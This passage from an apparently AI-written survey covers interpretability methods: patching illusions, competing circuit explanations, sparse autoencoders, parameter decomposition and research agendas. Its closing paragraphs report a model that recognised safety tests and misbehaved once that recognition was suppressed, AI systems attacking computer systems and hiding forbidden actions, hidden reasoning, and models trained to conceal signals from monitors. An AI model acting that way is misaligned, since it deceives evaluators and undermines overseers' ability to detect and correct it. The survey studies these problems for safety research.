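Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the position of the repeated name, which the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. DAS trains a direction until patching along it has the effect that a proposed algorithm predicts. They ran it on the activations of an MLP layer between the two groups of heads and on the residual stream just after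 that layer. The original study had found this MLP layer unimportant.

The table shows how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average, and a negative value means the lead grew.

| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the same direction, without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
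| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have a similar effect. In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappears when the researchers remove a part that can't influence the answer by itself, and all of it disappears when they replace the whole layer. The two-activation example shows the same pattern. It can easily occur in this layer because the layer has 3,072 activations but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later layers.

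Makelov and colleagues found that the direction also worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so it was not merely specific to its training examples. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction, with an even stronger effect, so nothing the layer had learned could have been responsible. They expect such directions in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

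Earlier researchers could make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, by editing a layer that didn't seem to store the tower's location. The same effect may explain why this worked. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is nearly equivalent to a patch of this kind, so its success does not reveal where the model stored the fact.

### What remains disputed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reproduced the main measurements in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* but rejected the word "illusion".

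Wu and colleagues' most technical objection uses a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third activation therefore carries the signal. Yet when they removed the part of that direction that the output ignores, only 20% of its effect remained. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, even the correct direction would count as an illusion.

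However, the calculation depends on whether we rescale the direction after removing part of it. The removal shortens the direction, and patching normally requires a length of 1. With rescaling, the correct direction keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues thought rescaling would make the result worse, but that doesn't follow from their numbers. Rescaling doesn't fix the test either, because the misleading direction, which mixes the first two activations, then keeps its full effect too. The output depends on only one combination of the three activations, so removing everything that doesn't affect the output always leaves that combination. This network is too small for the test to separate good directions from bad ones, and the result is weak evidence about GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

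Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments on two grounds. Patching along the direction in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components normally share such a job, so one that removes nearly half of the correct name's lead is important. In the experiments on facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer.

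The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of a mechanism. In the two-activation example, one could say that the layer does nothing, or that it contains two directions whose effects always cancel. Both descriptions fit every measurement. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first, because exact cancellation seems unlikely to be common and because random weights give the same result. They admit that their view assumes an MLP layer is a meaningful unit. If an analyst is free to mix activations from different components, the misleading direction can become the natural one. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information, and want methods to find them.

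Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest a check that doesn't require settling this. They compare every trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, since patching the whole state involves no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. For example, the two diagonals in the table above have effects of +1 and −1 on m, which add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

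Such excesses are common. On a movie-review task, patching along one trained direction in a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. DAS usually trains a direction to make the new answer as likely as possible, which rewards overshooting. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust has some excess, at 140.7% against 123.6% for replacing the entire state. The direction may still be right, but the extra 17 points are not additional evidence for it.

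This kind of error always involves foreknowledge, because DAS needs a proposed algorithm before it can search for a direction that behaves as the algorithm predicts. Hiding the algorithm from the person who runs the search would not change the result, because the algorithm is already part of the training objective.

### Several correct circuits for one small network

Even with accurate measurements and no misleading patches, more than one explanation may pass every test. For example, a network with four hidden neurons could report whether two bits, x and y, are different. Two of the neurons compute ReLU(x − y), the other two compute ReLU(y − x), and the network answers "different" if any of them is active.

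A circuit needs at least one neuron of each kind to give the right answer on all four inputs. Nine of the 15 possible circuits qualify. Four of these are minimal, meaning that no neuron can be left out, and some of the four share no neurons. Collecting more data wouldn't help choose among the nine circuits, because there are only four possible inputs and all nine give the right answer on each.

Each circuit also has more than one interpretation. The last step could be read as "at least one of the two neurons is active" or "exactly one is active". The two neurons are never active together, so both readings fit every input. With four minimal circuits and two interpretations of each, a network with four hidden neurons already has eight perfect explanations.

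Méloux had examined this problem with other colleagues earlier in 2025, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. As Méloux and colleagues summarise that work, exhaustive searches of toy networks found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. This happened with both of the usual strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for the parts of the network that match it.

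### When any algorithm fits

The second strategy, causal abstraction, is especially vulnerable because the analyst also chooses how to match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. It tests the match by swapping a variable's value between inputs and checking whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a network takes three bits, x, y and z, and outputs whether the number of 1s is odd or even. It converts the bits to a single number, 4x + 2y + z, and looks up the answer in a stored table, with no intermediate steps. Three different algorithms still pass the swapping test perfectly as explanations of this network. One first checks whether x and y differ, another first checks y and z, and the third first checks x and z.

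For the first algorithm, we can relabel each of the eight states by three facts: whether x and y differ, the value of x, and the value of z. Together, these identify the state exactly. To swap the algorithm's variable, we change the first fact and move the network to the state with the new combination. The other algorithms have similar relabellings. The table shows the result when the base input is 000 and the source input is 100.

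| First step of the algorithm | Value taken from the source | Answer it predicts | State we move the network to | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare x and y | Different | Odd | 2 (input 010) | Odd |
| Compare y and z | Same | Even | 0 (input 000) | Even |
| Compare x and z | Different | Odd | 1 (input 001) | Odd |

The first two algorithms predict opposite answers, and the network's output matches both predictions because each relabelling moves the network to a different state. These matches come from the mapping, though in the test they count as evidence about the network.

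The mapping requires only that a hidden state distinguish the inputs and that later layers be able to produce every answer. Random networks often meet both conditions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. According to Méloux and colleagues, this result shows that existing causal abstraction methods can produce explanations even for random networks.

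The most common safeguard is to allow only linear mappings, in which each variable corresponds to a set of directions. In the lookup network, the hidden state is a single number, so a linear mapping can only replace all of it. The network's answer would then match each algorithm's prediction half the time, which is no better than guessing, and we would correctly reject all three. But if a real network doesn't store its variables linearly, we will reject a true explanation. Linear mappings are not completely safe either. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an observation by Sutter and colleagues that a trained linear mapping sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the mapping has learned part of the task.

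Other restrictions also exclude some false explanations at the price of an assumption.

| Restriction | What it helps to exclude | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mappings only | Arbitrary relabellings of states | Variables lie along straight directions |
| Patching in the residual stream instead of inside a layer | Directions that activate an unused path | The variable passes through the stream at that point |
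| Testing on new names and sentence templates | Mappings that memorised their training examples | The new examples vary whatever matters |
| A limit on the size of the explanation | Elaborate explanations that fit by chance | The real mechanism is fairly simple |
| Predicting the results of many different interventions | Circuits that leave out duplicate parts | Abnormal states reveal how the network normally works |

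The last restriction would help with the four-neuron network. A two-neuron circuit implies that removing one of its neurons would ruin the answer, but the network still works because of the duplicate. Only a description that includes all four neurons predicts this correctly. But to decide between "at least one" and "exactly one", the analyst has to force two neurons to be active together, which never happens in normal use. The patching illusion also came from forcing a network into a state it never reaches.

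Méloux and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct explanation. They propose that researchers first state which questions an explanation should answer and what form it may take, and then report how uncertain the result is. If several explanations answer the questions equally well, researchers should report them all. The standard is sensible, but nobody can list every explanation of a large model, and an analyst's preferences can still affect the choice of questions.

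An expected answer is particularly dangerous when several explanations can pass the same test, because the first one to pass is likely to be the one the analyst had in mind, and the analyst then has no reason to look for others. A blind analyst would also find an explanation that passes and have no way of knowing about the others. Several blind analysts working separately could show that more than one explanation passes by reaching different answers. If they agreed, that would be weaker evidence that only one does, since people who learned the same methods tend to try the same algorithms first.

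## Finding a basis that nobody can guess

Analysts who have learned the same mathematics can all overlook a computation that it doesn't describe. Researchers could interpret the networks for modular addition using the Fourier basis, which mathematicians had worked with for about two centuries before anyone trained such a network. They have no comparable hint for a language model or a model of DNA. Such a model may compute with quantities that nobody has named, so researchers have to find both the directions and their meanings in the network itself.

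### More features than neurons

An analyst with no better idea will usually start with single neurons, and superposition makes them a poor choice. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is present, the network adds that feature's direction to the activations. A later layer reads the feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the feature's corresponding number, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero.

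| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readings are right when one feature is present and wrong when two are, which is why superposition needs features to be rare. Neither neuron means much by itself, because neuron 1 has the same value for B as for C, and neuron 2 has the same value when A is present as when nothing is.

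*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied superposition in small trained networks, compares it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero numbers from a few measurements. Compressed-sensing algorithms are much more powerful than a single network layer, so their known limits also limit how much superposition a network can use. The comparison gives some reason for hope, because these algorithms work without information about what the numbers mean. But an engineer using compressed sensing normally knows what each sensor measured, while an interpretability researcher has to discover the features' directions and values at the same time, which is much harder.

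### Learning a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders are the most common attempt at this. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc × x + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec × z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and z gives the strength of each direction for this input. As Korznikov and colleagues describe the standard method, training minimises

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

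The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activation, and the second penalizes each direction used. Dictionaries typically have 16 to 64 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions.

The method needs no labels, but its formula builds in assumptions about the answer. It can describe an activation only as a sum of directions, and it favors sums with few terms. If features are not independent, this can make the autoencoder learn directions that don't match the model's own features. In the example above, suppose that A and B often occur together. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. If an autoencoder has learned A and B, the penalty for describing this sum is 2λ. If it has added a separate direction for "A and B", the penalty is only λ and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favors adding a direction for a feature that the model doesn't have.

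Researchers can measure such errors only on artificial data, where they know the features. In an easier version of their test with 3,200 features, Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common and independent of the others. They also gave each autoencoder two figures that nobody knows for a real model, the right dictionary size and the right average number of active features (20). Even so, three of the four designs found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, reproduced about two thirds of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, allows exactly the same number of active directions on every input, and it recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think that this hard limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. But TopK did much worse once some features were rarer than others, so its near-perfect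 result depended on unusually convenient data.

Real features are also related to each other. For example, every poodle is a dog. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built a larger artificial test with correlated and hierarchical features, and again found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. One autoencoder with a more flexible design improved its reconstructions by exploiting the noise that superposition creates, without learning the true features, so a more powerful autoencoder may just be better at fitting noise.

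### Agreement between runs

For a real model, researchers can at least train the autoencoder twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that researchers should treat the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

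TopK autoencoders were less consistent between runs than the older design with the penalty shown above, although they did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The two results are compatible because the studies used different data. Still, they suggest that agreement between runs isn't a safe substitute for correctness, since two runs can produce the same mistake.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) partly explains the disagreement. It estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording or spelling. In an artificial model, such features arose because several runs had found the same small group of dimensions but had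 drawn different axes within it, much as we could describe the same two neurons by a and b or by p and q. When runs disagree in this way, the model may be using a structure that has no natural axes.

### A count that lies on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found such a structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Much of the text that language models train on has lines of limited width, so a model has to predict where each line will break. It receives tokens, not letters, yet it must count the characters in the line so far, compare the count with the line width and check whether the next word fits. Their paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

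The researchers knew the task, so they first guessed which quantities the model would represent. They trained probes for these quantities and patched activations, but made little progress. In hindsight, they write, they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. They then used a learned dictionary of 10 million features and traced which ones influenced the line break. Ten of these features tracked the character count. For instance, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65.

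The overlapping ranges suggested that the ten features were pieces of something continuous. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these averages, and within them the counts formed a twisting curve, a little like a helix. The ten features mark points along this curve, and two or three are active at a time. The curve is a compromise between a single straight line, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would take 150 dimensions.

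An analyst who expected a straight line would have found strong evidence for one, because a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. A probe can do this even when the points don't form a straight line, just as you can tell which step of a spiral staircase someone is on from their height above the ground.

The curve also explains how the model compares the current count with the line width to detect the end of a line, a step that is hard to see in a list of features. The line width lies on its own curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. A head then responds strongly when the difference between the two numbers falls within a particular range, and several heads with different offsets give a more precise estimate.

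Several interventions support this account. Deleting the six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but not other tokens. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also used the account to construct "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the counting.

Gurnee and colleagues say that dictionaries impose a "complexity tax" by breaking one quantity into many pieces. But they could avoid that complexity here only because they recognised the quantity. To draw the curve, they had to sort the activations by character count, and nobody can sort by a variable they haven't thought of. They acknowledge that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to express as a number.

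Such curves are not universal either, so an analyst who now expects one wherever a model counts will sometimes be wrong. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looked for them in how three open models represent four other ordered quantities, including bracket depth and indentation. It found simple curves with features spaced along them when the model could work out the quantity from individual tokens. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract a meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

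### Splitting up the weights

Even a perfect dictionary of activations would not show how the weights turn one set of activations into the next. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that if training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, researchers should look for them there. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

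The two-neuron layer with four puzzling coefficients contains a single such part:

| 0.72 0.96 |
| 0.96 1.28 | = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) × (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ

Part of a layer might read the direction p and write 2p. Most layers are sums of many such parts, and the same weights can usually be split in many ways. Consider a layer that passes on the values of two neurons, a and b, unchanged. We could split it into parts that copy a and b, or into parts that copy the directions p and q. If every input in the data lies along p or q, the split by neurons needs both parts for every input, while the split by p and q needs only one. Parameter decomposition therefore selects p and q without anyone having to guess them.

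*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which estimates each part's influence from gradients and keeps the most influential parts. It required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more practical by using simple parts like the one above, each belonging to one weight matrix. The newer version learns to predict which parts matter for an input and removes the others by random amounts. It was also better at finding the known mechanisms in toy networks.

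Removing parts at random can overlook parts that cancel each other out. Suppose that one part adds 5 to a neuron and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they look irrelevant, but removing only one may change the answer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal does the most damage, and train the decomposition to withstand it. This demanding test addresses the sort of hidden cancellation that caused the dispute over patching.

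The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The parts it found in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, which supports the view that single heads are poor units of analysis. Two of these parts work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected. This kind of test doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, because researchers can see when an edit fails.

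The method itself assumes that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, since otherwise there would be nothing to separate. Braun and colleagues also assume that the mechanisms add up in a simple way, and they say that only experiments can show whether this is true of real networks. Bushnaq and colleagues call the parts they find strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

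### A toy that did not contain the expected answer

Toy networks are useful for checking a method only if their designers know what the networks do. One of the toy networks that Braun and colleagues built to test parameter decomposition had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. For each input x, it had to output ReLU(x) plus a copy of x that bypassed the neurons. Most inputs were zero at any given time.

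The trained network did better than the obvious strategy of computing 50 functions perfectly and ignoring the rest. If an active input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, ignoring its function gives an average squared error of 1/6, so that strategy's average error over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.083. The network seemed to be computing in superposition, sharing its neurons among all 100 functions.

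Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another reason. The designers had spread the 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions, using random directions that were not quite perpendicular. The bypass therefore didn't deliver x but x − Mx, where the matrix M mixes small amounts of the inputs together. The correct output was ReLU(x) + x, so the neurons had to supply

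ReLU(x) + x − (x − Mx) = ReLU(x) + Mx

The designers did not intend the second term. When Bhagat and colleagues removed it, the network no longer beat the obvious strategy on sparse inputs. Making the term larger increased the network's advantage, up to a point. A network trained with the mixing term also lost its advantage soon after it was switched to clean data. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reverse-engineer the original network, but these results are convincing evidence that its advantage came from correcting the unintended noise.

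Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a way to get the behaviour the designers had wanted. They removed the bypass and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. To see why this matters, compare a network that gets one function right and is off by 1 on another with a network that is off by 0.8 on both:

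| | Errors 0 and 1 | Errors 0.8 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Average fourth power | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Squaring the error favours learning one function and ignoring another, while raising it to the fourth power favours learning both moderately well. The new network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and the obvious strategy's loss was about 28 times as high as the new network's.

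The network's mechanism is fairly simple. Each input activates its own codeword, a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights roughly undo the input weights. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto another input's codeword of the same length, the strongest output was always the second input's. They also built copies of the network by hand, with only three adjustable numbers. A copy with the trained network's codewords had a 13% higher loss than the trained network, and a copy with codewords they designed themselves did about as well as the first copy. They haven't explained the remaining gap.

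Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so part of this correction came from the people who made the mistake. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which summarises the dispute, accepts that the new network computes in superposition. Before the correction, a method that found 100 separate mechanisms in the original toy model would have looked successful because it matched what the designers believed, while any other result would have looked like a fault in the method, even if it was right.

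### Concepts that experts had to learn

In some fields, a model may have learned things that no person knows. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the continuation it selected from a worse one in the same position. They had no names for these directions, so they needed other ways to decide which to keep.

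To pass the novelty test, a direction had to be easier to construct from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. The researchers also tested whether the concept could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.

The researchers then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn the surviving concepts. The players first attempted a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. With so few players, it's hard to tell how much they gained from the concepts and how much from practice with AlphaZero's style of play. The experiment shows that the directions pick out something people can learn, but not that AlphaZero uses them to choose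 its moves. Still, it's a rare case of researchers testing a feature without first putting it into words.

Biology has so far provided fewer tests of this kind, because researchers usually compare features with existing databases. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known biological concepts, compared with up to 46 neurons. This is a good argument against using neurons as the basis, but it doesn't test the features that matched no concept, which are the ones an analyst couldn't have guessed.

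Cases where a feature doesn't match the database are more interesting. One feature in ESM-2 marked a short pattern called a Nudix box in a protein whose entry didn't list one, and another database confirmed that the protein has one. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) found a feature in their genome model Evo 2 that was active on viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and also on CRISPR spacers, which are part of the bacterial immune system. The activity on spacers makes sense because bacteria copy them from viruses. In both cases biologists could check the surprising activity against known facts. For a truly new concept, they would need to use the feature to predict a measurement nobody has made, and then run the experiment.

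### Understanding everything, or solving a problem

Researchers disagree about what to aim for when they don't know the answer in advance. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. He compares less ambitious methods to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He also thinks deep understanding is more likely to carry over to future models that work differently.

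Gao's measures of success don't require a known answer. Researchers could write an explanation of when each feature is active, replace the model's activations with what the explanations predict, and check whether the model still performs well. They could also remove everything outside a proposed circuit. He admits that all existing methods score "precisely zero" on the strictest measures devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He thinks this shows there is plenty of progress left to measure.

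Gao's main evidence is a project that trained sparse models from scratch to be easier to interpret. The circuits in these models for simple behaviours need only about six neurons and attention channels. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. This approach partly avoids the problem of finding a basis, since the researchers train the network to use a basis that people can read. Gao expects it could be extended to existing models, but this has not yet been shown.

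One reader replied that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. An analyst who looked up only the relevant parts would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. In practice, backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make even approximate arguments difficult. ARC's mechanistic estimates don't require a person to hold all the detail, because they let an algorithm use explanations that no person could follow.

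Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a concrete task that stands in for a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to stop exploring after about two weeks and look for a task that could show whether their insights are real.

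Their leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it often recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers were able to change the model's behaviour while understanding very little of its mechanism.

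The DeepMind team applies the same standard to its own past work. It spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders' scores for reconstruction and sparsity, but says it learned little from those scores about whether the method was useful. It learned more from trying autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were often disappointing. The team now considers them good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but says researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. This would make autoencoders most valuable for finding a basis that nobody can guess, although they also found well-described features in networks with random weights.

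A practical task gives clear feedback, but a method can succeed at it for the wrong reason. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that picks up only a model's explicit plans to lie. It could get a perfect benchmark score and still miss real deception. They recommend regularly looking for such gaps, and point out that some tasks test understanding directly, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. A supporter of Gao's view warns that if developers use a signal from inside the model to improve its behaviour, they may train it to hide that signal.

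Anthropic has moved in the same direction as DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be a full account of how models work, built by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is the need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

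Each of these aims suggests its own standard of success. If an investigation has found the cause of an incident, removing that cause should prevent the behaviour when researchers recreate the situation. A monitor is useful if it catches misbehaviour that the model's written output doesn't reveal, but this is harder to judge because nobody can count the cases it misses. Researchers can estimate how often it misses them by planting bad behaviour in a model and seeing how often the monitor detects it, although planted behaviours may be easier to detect than those that arise naturally.
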